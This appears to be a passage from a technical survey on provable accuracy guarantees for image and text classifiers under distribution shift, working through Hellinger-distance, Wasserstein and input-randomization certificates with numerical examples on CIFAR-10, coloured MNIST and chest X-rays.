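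The covariate shift assumption is more useful when the source covers everything that occurs in the target. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) gives algorithms that estimate the target average of any bounded function from labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. If the function is 1 for a correct certified label and 0 otherwise, its target average is the certified accuracy on the target. No such algorithm can help with targets A and B, since the source contains none of their images.

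### Estimating the distance between two domains

A developer can instead assume that the target lies within a stated distance of the source. The Hellinger and Wasserstein certificates in the next two sections rely on this assumption. Checking it requires estimating the distance, which takes very large samples in high dimensions.

Some distances between distributions depend on how much their probability mass overlaps. Two finite collections of photographs usually have no image in common, whether or not they come from the same domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that one such distance, the L1 distance, cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The Hellinger distance has the same problem because it also depends on overlap.

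The Wasserstein distance takes into account how close the images are, but a sample still approaches its distribution slowly in high dimensions. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), the expected distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), where k is the number of dimensions and is at least 3. No faster rate holds in general. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^k times as many points. This factor is about 1,000 in 10 dimensions, and it has 925 digits for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Halving the typical error of an ordinary average takes only four times as many points in any dimension.

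Two 32-by-32 colour images of pure static, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1, are typically about 22.6 apart. With two samples of 10,000 such images each, even the closest pairs between the samples will be more than 20 apart, so the Wasserstein distance between the samples will also be more than 20. Yet both samples come from the same domain, so the true distance is zero.

Real images vary less than random static. *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (2021) notes that the convergence rate adapts to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways the data can vary. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving the distance would still take about a million times as many images.

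A better estimator would not solve the problem. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) proved in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* that no estimator of the distance has a worst-case error that shrinks much faster than n^(−1/k). If the two domains differ only in a few directions, the rate depends mainly on the number of those directions, but they give evidence that no fast algorithm can take advantage of this structure.

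*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow rate by giving bounds for robust training in which the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2). But the bounds still depend on the distance between source and target, which the developer must learn in some other way.

Even a known distance between source and target would not determine the error on the target. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on images in new art styles and on corrupted versions of those images in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*. One classifier's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% on domains at the same distance from the source. Targets A and B are an extreme case, because their images are identical but the shape rule has an error of 0% on one and 100% on the other.

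### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory offers sharper or more modest guarantees. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compares a classifier h with every candidate f in the class. Let M be the largest amount by which the rate of disagreement between h and f on the target exceeds the error of f on the source. No target labels are necessary to estimate M, and

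err_T(h) ≤ M + λ.

This follows from taking f to be the best joint classifier h*. On the target, h disagrees with h* at a rate of at most M plus the source error of h*. Adding the target error of h* gives the bound M + λ.

In the digits example, a classifier that follows shape on half the target images and colour on the other half disagrees with each rule half the time, so M is 50%. λ is zero for both targets. The resulting guarantee of 50% is the best possible, whereas the 2010 bound gives 100%.

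Stavropoulos's method also helps when some labels are wrong. If wrong labels cause the best classifier to err on 25% of images, and the target is identical to the source, then λ is 50% and the 2010 bound on this classifier's target error is 75%. Training for a small M lowers the bound to about 50%, which is still twice the best classifier's error. In the worst case, λ remains unavoidable.

In another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner compares labelled source data with unlabelled target data, then either rejects the whole target or returns a classifier with a guarantee. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives such algorithms for neural networks without assumptions about the target distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related model in which the classifier abstains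 only on individual inputs that seem unlike the source.

Either kind of refusal would be sensible for targets A and B. But the learner must accept a target whose images have the same distribution as the source images, even if all the labels are reversed. The general guarantee still holds in that case only because it includes λ, which is then 100%.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider hospitals that have no data of their own and must rely on models from elsewhere. From a given class, they keep every classifier whose error is below a chosen limit at each source hospital. On any target, the learned classifier's error must be not much higher than that of the worst classifier they kept. This is achievable without assumptions about the target, but the guarantee can be weak. On Coloured MNIST, the shape rule is wrong on 25% of the images in each training domain, while the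 colour rule is wrong on 20% in one and 10% in the other. Any limit that keeps the shape rule therefore also keeps the colour rule, which is wrong on 90% of the images when the colours are reversed, so the guarantee permits an error that high.

In the worst case, the number of labelled source examples required grows in proportion to the number of source domains. Dwork and colleagues found that this growth disappears if the comparison also includes classifiers that fail on a small fraction of the domains, such as 1%. Including them can weaken the guarantee, because the worst classifier in the comparison may then be worse.

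### What labelled target images buy

Testing a finished classifier on the target takes far fewer labels than learning a new one. Dwork and colleagues proved that a small labelled target sample does not reduce the worst-case number of source examples needed for learning. The target sample begins to help only at around (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, where ε is the permitted excess error, and that many would be enough to learn from the target alone. The number of labels needed to test one fixed classifier does not depend on v.

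Suppose a developer certifies 500 independent labelled images from the target, and 60% have the correct label with a radius of at least r. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. With confidence 1 − δ, the true certified accuracy is at least

0.60 − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted margin is √(2.996/1,000), or 0.055, so the certified accuracy on that domain is at least about 54.5%. The margin does not depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the distance from the source. An exact binomial limit, the kind randomized smoothing uses for its votes, gives about 56%. The developer would need about 15,000 images to reduce the Hoeffding margin to one percentage point.

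Allowing for smoothing's 0.1% chance of error lowers the 54.5% by at most 0.1 points.

The developer must choose the classifier, the noise level and r before looking at the 500 results. A developer who tests ten classifiers on the same images and reports the best should divide δ by ten, which reduces the guarantee to 52.7%. The images must also be independent draws from the domain. Five hundred slides from 20 patients would not be independent, because slides from one patient resemble each other.

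The result covers only the domain that supplied the images, because Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average over that distribution. If the shape classifier gets 500 out of 500 images right on target A, its accuracy there is at least 94.5%, but its accuracy on B is still zero. Similarly, a test at one hospital does not cover another hospital, or the same hospital after it buys a new scanner.

A guarantee for new hospitals in general would require a random sample of hospitals. If a developer tests the classifier at 20 randomly chosen hospitals and finds an average certified accuracy of 60%, the same inequality with n = 20 gives a lower bound of about 33% on the population average. The accuracy at any particular hospital could be much lower.

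## A bound for every distribution that overlaps enough with the source

In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) proved a bound on the average loss for every distribution that overlaps enough with the source, meaning that its Hellinger distance from the source is at most a chosen ρ. These distributions form the uncertainty set. The developer needs only the mean and variance of the loss on source data and an upper limit on the loss, so the method works for networks of any size, including those the developer can query but not inspect.

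### Densities as unit vectors

Let p and q be the probability densities of the source and the target over pairs of an input and its label. Their Hellinger distance H satisfies

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) dz.

The integral is 1 if the domains are identical and 0 if no pair can occur in both, so H lies between 0 and 1. For plain classification error, the bound follows from a geometric argument:

1. Treat √p as a vector with one coordinate for every possible pair z. Its squared length is the integral of p, which is 1, so √p is a unit vector. So is √q.
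2. The dot product of the two vectors is 1 − H². If H is at most ρ, the angle between them is at most arccos(1 − ρ²).
3. Split the coordinates into pairs that the classifier gets right and pairs that it gets wrong. The part of √p on the wrong pairs has a squared length equal to the source error e. The angle between √p and the space of vectors that are zero on all the wrong pairs is therefore arcsin √e.
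4. The angle between √q and that space can be larger by at most arccos(1 − ρ²).

The squared sine of the target's angle is the target error, so

target error ≤ sin²(arcsin √e + arccos(1 − ρ²)).

With e = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the two angles are 12.9° and 8.1°, so the bound is sin²(21.0°), or about 12.9%. The table gives the bound for several source errors and the value of ρ at which each bound reaches 100%.

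| Source error | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | Bound reaches 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 25.4% | 53.7% | ρ = 0.95 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 36.9% | 66.0% | ρ = 0.88 |
| 20% | 32.4% | 60.5% | 85.9% | ρ = 0.74 |
| 40% | 54.1% | 80.4% | 97.4% | ρ = 0.61 |

Weber and colleagues state the theorem for ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. The angles add up to 90° at the upper end of this range, so extending it would not give any useful bounds.

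Their own proof uses three vectors: √q, √p, and √p multiplied by the loss. The matrix of dot products between any three vectors has a non-negative determinant, and this restricts how far the average loss can move. The argument also covers losses with intermediate values. For a loss between 0 and M with mean μ and variance s² on the source, the bound is

μ + 2·sin θ·cos θ·s + sin²θ·(M − μ − s²/(M − μ)),

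where cos θ = 1 − ρ². If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then s² = e(1 − e) and this becomes the squared sine above.

### What a given distance allows

A target can contain kinds of images that the source never contains. If their share is m and the rest of the target matches the source, the distance is √(1 − √(1 − m)). Such images make up 2% of the target at a distance of 0.1, 17% at 0.3 and 44% at 0.5.

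A target can also contain the same images as the source in different proportions. If the inputs that the classifier gets wrong become about 2.6 times as common and those it gets right become about 8% rarer, a source error of 5% rises to 12.9%. The Hellinger distance between the two distributions is then 0.1. This target attains the bound, so nobody can prove a tighter one from the source error and ρ alone.

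Assuming covariate shift does not help either if each input has only one possible label, because the harmful target just described is itself a covariate shift. It changes how often inputs occur but not their labels.

This worst case occurs on a real benchmark, the coloured digits. In the version that Qiao and colleagues used, colour agrees with the label on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. If nothing else differs, the distance between the two domains is about 0.58. The colour rule has a source error of 15%. At this distance, the bound on its target error is 90%, which is also its actual error on the test images.

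Label noise gives the shape rule an error of 25% in both domains, but its bound is 96%. At any fixed ρ, a higher source error gives a higher bound, so choosing by this certificate would again favour the colour rule. The certificate correctly shows that the colour rule could fail badly, but it can't be used to identify the shape rule as the safer choice.

### Adding pointwise certificates

Weber and colleagues describe certified adversarial robustness as a separate topic and do not apply their theorem to certified accuracy, but the extension is straightforward. For a chosen radius r, the loss can be set to 0 if the classifier gives the correct label with a certified radius of at least r, and to 1 otherwise. The mean loss is then the certified error at radius r, and the theorem bounds it on every target within distance ρ.

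If the certified accuracy on the source is 60%, the certified error is 40%. The table then gives a certified accuracy on the target of at least 45.9% at ρ = 0.1, 19.6% at ρ = 0.3 and 2.6% at ρ = 0.5. Each pointwise certificate covers small perturbations of one target image, while the population bound limits how many target images lack a correct certificate of the required size after the distribution shift.

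This argument also applies to randomized smoothing, even though its certificates depend on random noise. The noise has the same distribution in both domains and is independent of the images, so it adds nothing to the Hellinger distance. As before, false certificates lower the guaranteed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

The 60% must hold for the whole source domain. If it comes from a sample of 500 images, the Hoeffding margin calculated earlier reduces it to about 54.5%, and the guarantee at ρ = 0.1 falls from 45.9% to about 40.4%.

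A similar calculation works for the average certified radius (ACR). Weber and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the mean of any non-negative quantity, which can be written as

(√μ·cos θ − (s/√μ)·sin θ)²,

as long as the expression in brackets is not negative. If the ACR on the source were 0.46 and the radii, with errors at zero, had a standard deviation of 0.30, the ACR on any target within ρ = 0.1 would be at least 0.37.

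### Experiments on images and text

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for large networks on standard datasets: EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, BERT on Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They report the first non-vacuous guarantee of this kind for a network on ImageNet.

All their certificates hold with 99% confidence. They computed confidence limits for the mean and variance of the loss because they could not treat the test sample as the source distribution. A finite sample has a Hellinger distance of 1 from any continuous distribution.

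For plain error, only the mean needs a confidence limit, because it determines the variance. If the observed error is 5% on 2,000 reviews, the size of the Yelp test set, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 8.4% on the true error at 99% confidence. Using this limit instead of the observed error raises the bound at ρ = 0.1 from 12.9% to 17.8%.

They also certified the AUC of two-class image classifiers. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Because it depends on pairs of examples and both can shift, a distance of 0.1 for single examples becomes 0.14 for pairs. A later paper, *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), bounds the risk of poor answers under distribution shift for language models that look up documents before they respond.

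To compare the bound with actual errors, Weber and colleagues randomly changed the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp. They made 100,000 new distributions by thinning classes out, removing them or adding unseen ones. The certificates held, but with a clear gap between the bound and the measured errors. Random sampling may have missed the worst cases, and the certificate also covers many changes other than class proportions.

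The second reason can make the bound much higher than the actual error. Removing one of ten equally common classes moves the distribution by a distance of 0.23. At that distance, a source error of 5% gives a bound of 27.1%, but the actual error could rise to at most 5.6%, which would happen if the classifier had made no mistakes on the removed class.

In another experiment, Weber and colleagues mixed two coloured-digit domains, with colour always matching the label in the source and never in the target. The classifier made no errors on the source. If a share γ of a mixture comes from the source, the mixture's distance from the source is √(1 − √γ), and the error bound for a classifier without source errors is 1 − γ, the share of images from the target. A classifier that relied entirely on colour would be wrong on exactly those images, which explains why they found the certificate quite tight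 here. The certificate would be the same for a classifier that relied on shape, even though it would make no errors.

### Tighter bounds for narrower sets of targets

A developer who knows more about how the target can differ from the source can obtain a better guarantee. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, divide the source into groups, for example by sex and label. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares in the source and q₁, q₂ and so on their shares in the target, the distance limit becomes

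Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ)·(1 − Hᵢ²) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

where Hᵢ is the distance between the source and target versions of group i. When only the shares change, every Hᵢ is zero, and finding the worst target becomes a small optimization problem that a computer can solve exactly.

Suppose 80% of the source images are easy, with an error of 2%, and 20% are hard, with an error of 17%. The overall error is 5%. At ρ = 0.3, the share of hard images can rise to at most 60.5%, which gives an error of 11.1%. The general bound is 36.9%, because it also covers target distributions that put more weight on the misclassified images within each group.

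Kang and colleagues add a fairness condition requiring each label to be equally common in every sensitive group of the target. They tested the method on six data sets, including income and criminal-justice records. When only the shares changed, their bound was close to the worst of 30,000 randomly generated targets. When the groups themselves could change, they applied the theorem of Weber and colleagues within each group, and the bound was looser. They say this theorem has no tightness guarantee, but it is exact for plain error without further conditions. Combining it across groups may still give an inexact bound.

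*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) narrows the uncertainty set differently, by assuming that the ratio of target density to source density rises along a known ordering of the inputs. A hospital might assume, for example, that the ratio rises with patient age. Either kind of bound fails if the target changes in a way the developer has ruled out.

### Domains that barely overlap

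The certificate's main weakness is that it becomes vacuous when the domains share no inputs, however similar they look, because their Hellinger distance is then 1. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes the same problem for related measures, which reach their maximum even when the two sets of possible images lie arbitrarily close together. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) objects that natural images probably lie near a thin set rather than exactly on it, so no image is strictly impossible. This would bring the distance below 1, but a tiny overlap does little to improve the bound.

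Even distributions that partly overlap are often too far apart for a useful bound. Two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart have a Hellinger distance of √(1 − exp(−d²/8)). For a source error of 5%, the bound is 43% at d = 1 and 83% at d = 2, and it reaches 100% at d = 3.46. At d = 4 the distance is 0.93, which is beyond the useful range, even though about 2% of each curve still lies on the other's side of the midpoint.

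Small differences add up over the many pixels of an image. Suppose the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and normally distributed, and the target distribution shifted each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The total shift would be 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5 standard deviations, and the bound would be vacuous. Real pixel values are not independent, but the example shows how a change too small to notice in one pixel can nearly eliminate the overlap between the distributions of whole images.

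Real domains, such as X-rays from different hospitals, can overlap very little. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 images from the National Institutes of Health and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect results on the same task with four public collections.

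Such a network gives a lower limit on the Hellinger distance, because reducing each image to a yes-or-no answer cannot increase the distance. The error rates that Zech and colleagues measured imply a distance of at least about 0.98. Even for a classifier with no source errors, the bound would then be above 99.8%.

The actual loss between these hospitals was much smaller. A pneumonia classifier trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 on the National Institutes of Health images. A classifier trained on the National Institutes of Health images had an AUC of 0.750 on those images and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Most differences between the two hospitals' images evidently have little effect on the diagnosis, but all of them count towards the Hellinger distance.

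Large collections of web images overlap more. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network that identified which of three such collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For comparison, if a network could correctly assign 85% of the images from each of two domains, the distance between the domains would be at least 0.53, and a source error of 5% would give a bound of at least 71%.

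Some of these differences are unrelated to what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that networks could recognise the collections largely from traces of the images' original resolution, which remain after resizing. When the researchers grouped images by features that mostly reflect content, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance.

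This suggests measuring the distance between features instead of images. If a classifier uses only certain features of an image, the bound still holds when the distance is measured between the two joint distributions of features and labels. This distance is never larger than the original, by the data-processing inequality, which *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies to a family of divergences. It may still be large. Liu and He's linear classifier identified which collection an image came from with 78% accuracy, using features from a network that had never seen the collections' names. The poor grouping in Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiment therefore does not show that the feature distributions overlap well.

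The developer has to justify a value for ρ whichever distance they use. Training a network to tell the domains apart can show that a chosen ρ is too small, but a network that fails at the task doesn't show that ρ is large enough, since a better one might succeed. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is generally difficult and largely an open problem. Unlabelled target images are in principle enough to estimate the distance only under covariate shift, because otherwise it also depends on the target labels.

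In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) propose a way to estimate a plausible amount of future shift, measured by related divergences, but describe it as heuristic. Their method produces sets of possible labels that contain the correct one at a stated rate, which is guaranteed only if the real shift is no larger than the estimate.

Adding the same random noise to both domains can restore some of the missing overlap. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses this to bound the accuracy of smoothed classifiers in terms of how far images move.

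## A bound based on how far the data move

The Hellinger certificate is vacuous when two domains share no images, even if every target image is a barely altered source image. The Wasserstein distance is more useful here because it depends on how far the images have moved.

Suppose that someone pairs every source image with a target image that has the same label, and that the average distance within a pair is at most ρ. Suppose also that, for a fixed label, the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Averaging over the pairs gives

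target loss ≤ source loss + L·ρ.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance any such pairing achieves. The bound can fail without the same-label condition, as the counterexample to the theorem of Gokavarapu and colleagues shows. The developer can measure the source loss and sometimes calculate L, but ρ depends on the target, so it has to be obtained another way.

The bound is simple to apply to the average certified radius (ACR) of a smoothed classifier. Moving an image by a distance d lowers its certified radius by at most d, so L is 1. If misclassified images count as having a radius of zero, the ACR on the target is at least the ACR on the source minus ρ. The Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Sun, Mehra and colleagues has an ACR of 0.461 on clean images, so it keeps an ACR of at least 0.36 if images move by 0.1 on average. But brightening every pixel value by 0.1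 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

Plain error has no finite L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Researchers have therefore either used a smoother loss or added noise to the classifier's input.

### Limits on the network's sensitivity

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) gave an early certificate of this kind for neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They put a price γ on squared distance and, for each source image x with label y, searched for the altered image x′ that gives the maximum in

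φ(x, y) = max over x′ of [loss(x′, y) − γ·‖x′ − x‖²].

In any pair, the loss at the target image is at most φ plus γ times the squared distance. Averaging over the pairs gives

target loss ≤ average φ + γρ²,

where ρ now limits the root-mean-square distance within pairs.

This bound is valid only if the search finds the true maximum. Sinha and colleagues therefore assumed a smooth loss, whose gradient changes by at most a constant K per unit of distance. If γ is greater than K/2, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

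K tends to be very large in large networks, so γ must be large too. Since φ is never smaller than the loss at x, the bound is at least the source loss plus γρ². For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once ρ reaches 1/√γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 100 and 0.01 for γ = 10,000. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the gradient can jump, so there may be no finite K. Mehra and colleagues note that finding the maximum can then be NP-hard. A smaller γ can still be useful in training, but the search may stop at a local maximum and give a figure that is not a valid bound.

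In 2026, Gokavarapu and colleagues proposed using a verifier to obtain L for the simpler bound. Bound propagation, a method for certifying single inputs, can also give an upper limit on how fast a network's scores change. Multiplying this limit by the sensitivity of the loss to the scores gives L. The radius ρ is either a design choice or an upper confidence limit from data. The theorem holds for any valid limit but doesn't provide one. Their worked example has one-dimensional inputs, so the distance between two samples can be computed exactly by sorting them.

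A verified L is safe to use, but it may be too large to give a useful bound. Even the true value is large for an ordinary network. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. If the loss rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, L is at least 14, and the bound is already vacuous at ρ = 0.07.

### One random copy of each image

*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that does not depend on the network's sensitivity. The classifier randomizes the image once and returns the base classifier's answer for that copy. Because it does not take a vote over several copies, the same image can get different labels on different runs, and no single prediction has a certificate. The guarantee is for accuracy, meaning the probability of a correct answer averaged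 over the images and the noise.

The proof has three steps:

1. Pair source and target images with the same label so that the average distance within a pair is at most ε.
2. For two images a distance d apart, compare the distributions of their random copies. The chance of a correct answer can differ by at most the total variation between these distributions, which is the share of probability that they do not have in common. Let ψ(d) be an upper limit on it.
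3. Average over the pairs. If ψ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, Jensen's inequality says that the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance. The accuracies on the two domains therefore differ by at most ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation at distance d is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, which is the same as erf(d/(2√2·σ)). This gives

target accuracy ≥ source accuracy − erf(ε/(2√2·σ)).

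With σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, ε/2σ is 0.3125 and Φ(0.3125) is about 0.623, so the shift can cost at most about 24.5 percentage points. A classifier with 85% accuracy on the source would keep at least 60.5%. The cost depends only on the ratio of ε to σ:

| ε/σ | Largest possible loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 68.3 |

By Jensen's inequality, the bound calculated from the average distance also holds when the images move by different distances. For example, if half of them move by 1.0 and the rest stay where they are, the average is still 0.5, and the loss at σ = 0.8 is at most 23.4 points.

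The noise gives the classifier's accuracy a finite L. The error function is steepest at zero, where its slope is about 0.4/σ, so accuracy cannot fall faster than that, whatever the base classifier. More noise reduces this slope but usually lowers accuracy on the source data.

Pointwise certificates also imply a bound of this kind for a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. If the average move is ε, at most a share ε/r of the images can move by r or more. The accuracy on the target is therefore at least the source's certified accuracy at radius r, minus ε/r. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhai and colleagues, the classifier with plain Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5, so its accuracy is at least 33% after an average move of 0.05. If the classifier instead labels one random noisy copy per image, the same move lowers its accuracy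 on noisy copies by at most 8 percentage points.

### Distance along a transformation

Ordinary lighting changes can produce a very large Euclidean distance between the pixels of two images. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much of a specified transformation is needed to turn one image into the other, and by adding the noise to its parameters.

The colour transformation has three parameters, one each for the red, green and blue channels. It multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its parameter, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to making one channel about 1.5 times as strong relative to the other two.

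Brightness and saturation have one parameter each, and the noise is uniform between 0 and a. Accuracy can then fall by at most ε/a, where ε is the sum of the two parameter changes. Raising the brightness of every pixel by 0.1, in an image with a mean brightness of 0.5, requires a parameter of about 0.26. With a = 12, this lowers accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The proof requires the transformation to be additive, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with the sum of the parameters. Randomizing a shifted image is then the same as randomizing the original with shifted noise, and the overlap depends on two or three parameters instead of thousands of pixels. Kumar and colleagues prove additivity for their idealized transformations. For brightness and saturation, they prove it only for parameters of zero or more, so the certificate as stated does not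 cover a darker or duller target. A camera that clips bright areas to white also violates additivity, because no later adjustment can recover the lost detail.

Two other conditions limit which domains the certificate covers. An image must keep its label when it moves, so two examples with different labels are infinitely far apart. The distance is also infinite if no setting of the transformation turns one image into the other. For example, no colour adjustment turns a photograph into a sketch, so the colour certificate does not apply to a target domain of sketches.

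The label condition also requires every class to be equally common in both domains. If tumours appear in 20% of the source images and 30% of the target images, some images would have to change label, so the distance is infinite. Setting aside the share s of images that cannot be paired makes the bound finite again. The guaranteed accuracy then falls by at most a further s, or 10 points in this example.

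These conditions provide the information that was missing for targets A and B, which have identical images and opposite labels. For a transformation that rotates hue, target A is 120° from the source, since each green low digit becomes a red low digit with the same label. Target B is infinitely far away, because red images labelled "high" would have to change from high digits to low ones, which rotating hue cannot do. With Euclidean distance between pixels, both targets are at a finite distance, and no certificate can guarantee more than 50% accuracy at a radius that includes both. Choosing hue as the transformation therefore means assuming that shape determines the label.

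### Results on CIFAR-10 and house numbers

Kumar and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Training on a single graphics card took a few hours for the CIFAR-10 network and about twenty minutes for the SVHN network. Certifying each model at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds and used 100,000 noise samples, about as many as a pointwise certificate needs for one image.

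The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so the 100,000 samples presumably use each image about ten times with fresh noise. Samples that share an image are not independent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.9 points for 10,000 independent images, compared with 0.6 for 100,000, so the published guarantees for CIFAR-10 as a whole may be slightly too high.

For hue, Kumar and colleagues rotated all the colours in an image by a random angle from the full circle. An image and its hue-shifted version then have exactly the same distribution of random copies, so ψ is zero. The best network had a certified accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 for hue shifts of any size. A similar method for colour balance, which keeps one randomly chosen channel and sets the other two to zero, gave 87.1% for any colour shift. Neither guarantee needs a radius, and both hold as long as the target differs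 from the source only in hue or colour balance.

A classifier that randomises hue would also be unaffected by the reversed colours of Coloured MNIST. Moving from the training domains to the test domain changes the hue of at least 75% of the digits by 120° but leaves their shapes and labels the same. The classifier's accuracy would therefore be the same in the training and test domains, though no higher than 75% because of the wrong labels.

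In the other colour experiments, the certified accuracy falls as ε grows. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the measured accuracy of networks without input randomization on randomly shifted images. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network and fairly close to that of a network trained on randomized images. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, points out that searching for the worst shifts, instead of using random ones, could lower the measured accuracies further.

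The colour comparison used σ = 10 for the certificate, so a shift of 0.5 lowered the bound by only about 2 points. With so much noise, one channel is usually many times stronger than the other two, so the classifier can make little use of colour differences, much like the classifier that is given a single random channel.

With Euclidean distance, the theorem covers an attacker whose average change to the images is at most ε. Such an attacker can leave the most stable images unchanged and alter the vulnerable ones more, which a fixed limit per image does not allow. In simulations of this strategy on both data sets, the randomized classifier's guaranteed accuracy was well above the accuracy of an undefended network under attack.

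The bound works in both directions, so it can also apply to tampering with training data. Some techniques alter published images slightly so that a network trained on them fails on clean ones. If the average change is at most ε, a randomized classifier's accuracy on clean images is within ψ(ε) of its accuracy on altered validation images. The randomized classifier withstood the tampering in the experiments, but its overall accuracy was much lower.

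Kumar and colleagues know the radius in all these experiments because they made the shifts themselves. They chose random colour changes of a known average size, and for attacks they measured the average change on test images and added a margin for 99% confidence.

A developer can sometimes bound the distance to a real target in the same way, because any pairing of images with the same labels gives an upper limit on it. A hospital that buys a new scanner could scan 500 slides on both machines, measure the average distance between the two versions and add a margin for sampling error. This would avoid the slow estimation rates for unpaired samples, but it would cover only the change of scanner, not a change in patients. Fog and other weather have no such simple transformation, and Kumar and colleagues leave these shifts to future work.

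### Worst cases among a network's features

Mehra and colleagues measure distance between the features that a network computes just before its final layer. They use the framework of Sinha and colleagues to compare domain generalization methods, some of which already try to bring the features of different source domains closer. Only a linear layer lies between the features and the class scores, so searching for a worst case among features is much easier than searching among images.

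For a chosen radius, the algorithm moves each source example's features to increase the loss minus a penalty of γ times the squared distance moved. It adjusts γ until the root-mean-square distance matches the radius. Certifying 1,000 examples takes about a minute. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalized objective has a single peak only when γ is large enough, and stopping the search early gives a loss that is too low.

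Features have no natural scale, so a distance of 3 may be large in one network and trivial in another. Mehra and colleagues therefore find the nearest misclassified point to each source example. They use the distance between the source distribution and the distribution of these points as the unit. A shift of 1 unit can therefore make the classifier wrong on every example.

A guarantee for plain accuracy would therefore be zero at any distance of 1 or more. It would already be weak at a distance of 0.5, because a shift of that size could move at least a quarter of the examples to a wrong answer. One classifier still had between 75% and 90% accuracy on art styles and corrupted images at a distance of 1.2.

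The table shows results for a method that trains the network to make features similar across its source domains, before and after Mehra and colleagues added training on worst-case features. The digit results come from networks trained on digits rotated by 0° and 15°, and the art and photograph results come from networks trained on the cartoons and sketches in PACS. "Worst-case loss" is the certified loss at the same distance as the listed domain.

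| Unseen domain | Accuracy before (%) | Measured loss before | Worst-case loss before | Accuracy after (%) | Measured loss after | Worst-case loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated 30° | 92.1 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 86.9 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Digits rotated 45° | 65.6 | 1.21 | 3.76 | 54.5 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| Art | 73.2 | 0.82 | 2.63 | 74.2 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| Photographs | 91.6 | 0.35 | 2.14 | 89.4 | 0.48 | 1.27 |

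The extra training lowered the worst-case loss in every row, but it lowered accuracy on the rotated digits by 5 to 11 points. Assigning equal probability to each of the seven PACS classes gives a loss of 1.95. The worst-case losses for art and photographs were higher than this before the extra training and lower afterward.

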